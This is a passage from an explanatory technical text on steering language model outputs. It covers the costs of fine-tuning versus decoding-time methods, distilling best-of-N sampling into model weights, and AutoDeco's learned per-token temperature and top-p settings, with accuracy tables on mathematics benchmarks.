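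The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions. It falls to 75,000 answers if the decoding method needs a scorer that costs $4,000 to train. It rises to 1.25 million if the developer needs ten behaviours and has to train a separate model for each. A mask that adds a hundredth of a cent per answer would stay cheaper than fine-tuning for the first 100 million answers. A developer who moves to a new base model usually has to pay for fine-tuning again, but can often keep the mask or scorer.

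Users also notice delay. Zhou and colleagues report that InstructCTG ran more than four times as fast as NeuroLogic because it uses ordinary decoding.

### Storing the result of a search in the weights

*From Instruction to Output* (2026) suggests combining the approaches, with prompts for quick changes, fine-tuning for lasting alignment and decoding to enforce reliability. OpenAI's structured outputs already combine training with a token mask applied during decoding. Other hybrids generate better training data with decoding-time methods or train a better decoder.

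Distilling best-of-N is an example of the first kind. The developer samples N answers to each training prompt, keeps the one that a scorer rates highest, and fine-tunes the model on those answers. If this worked perfectly, a single answer from the fine-tuned model would score as well as the best of N answers from the original model.

In the earlier example with three possible answers, best-of-4 raised the chance of answer C, which has the highest reward, from 5% to 19%. A perfectly distilled model would give C 19% of the time with a single sample. The developer can then apply best-of-4 to the new model and distil again. Each of the four new answers is already equivalent to the best of four from the original model, so the best of them is equivalent to the best of 16. After two perfect rounds, the model would therefore give C 56% of the time with a single sample.

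Real training only approximates this, and imitation may miss what made the chosen answers good. In Yuan and colleagues' tests on nested functions, a model learned much less from imitating its own correct solutions than from reinforcement learning. Distillation also copies the scorer's mistakes into the weights, where lowering N can no longer remove them. A related fine-tuning method from Meng and colleagues distils token-by-token guidance instead of finished answers. With Llama-7B, it gave better control than the decoding method it was distilled from.

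### Training a model to set its own decoding

Hybrids of the second kind keep the model's weights fixed and train the decoder. *The End of Manual Decoding* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutoDeco, which adds two small networks to a language model. Before each token, one network sets the temperature and the other sets p for top-p sampling, both based on the model's hidden state. The decoder could then sample more randomly while the model works out a solution and less randomly when it states the answer.

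Nobody knows the right temperature for each token, so the networks learn from worked solutions instead. During training, AutoDeco adjusts them to raise the probability of the next token in a good solution. Ordinary top-p sampling gets in the way, because it cuts off unlikely tokens completely and a small change in p then usually has no effect that training could use. AutoDeco replaces the cut with a gradual one. With the tokens sorted from most to least likely, let c be the total probability up to and including a given token. If c is above p, the program multiplies that token's probability by

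exp(−30 × (c − p))

With p = 0.9, a token at c = 0.95 keeps 22% of its probability and a token at c = 1 keeps 5%. The program then rescales the probabilities so they sum to one. After training, the program can go back to the ordinary cut.

The networks trained for 400 steps on the models' own solutions to mathematics problems. The table shows average single-answer accuracy on four sets of competition problems.

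| Model | Greedy decoding | Sampling, τ = 1 | AutoDeco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 42.5% | 42.6% | 46.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 30.6% | 34.8% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 52.3% | 56.1% | 56.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.5% | 56.6% | 58.1% |

AutoDeco scored within a point of the best fixed settings, which the researchers found by trying many values on the test problems. No real user could do that, and the best values differ between tasks. For Llama-Nemotron-8B, the best temperature was 0.8 on one mathematics benchmark and 0.3 on graduate-level science questions. AutoDeco adds 1% to 2% to the running time.

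The gains are modest, and those outside mathematics are smaller than reported. The paper's stated average improvement over ordinary sampling is 4.4 points for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on four general benchmarks, but the individual scores in the paper give an average of only 1.6 points.

AutoDeco also gives users some control over decoding through plain-language requests. After extra training, the model lowered its average temperature from 0.72 to 0.61 when asked for less varied output, and the temperature fell for 99 of 100 questions. A request for no randomness at all should have brought the temperature close to zero, but it lowered it only modestly. A user who needs the same output every time still has to set the temperature to zero by hand.

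*Adaptive Decoding via Test-Time Policy Learning for Self-Improving Generation* (2026) also leaves the language model frozen, but it trains the decoding policy with reinforcement learning, so the policy learns from a task score instead of worked solutions.
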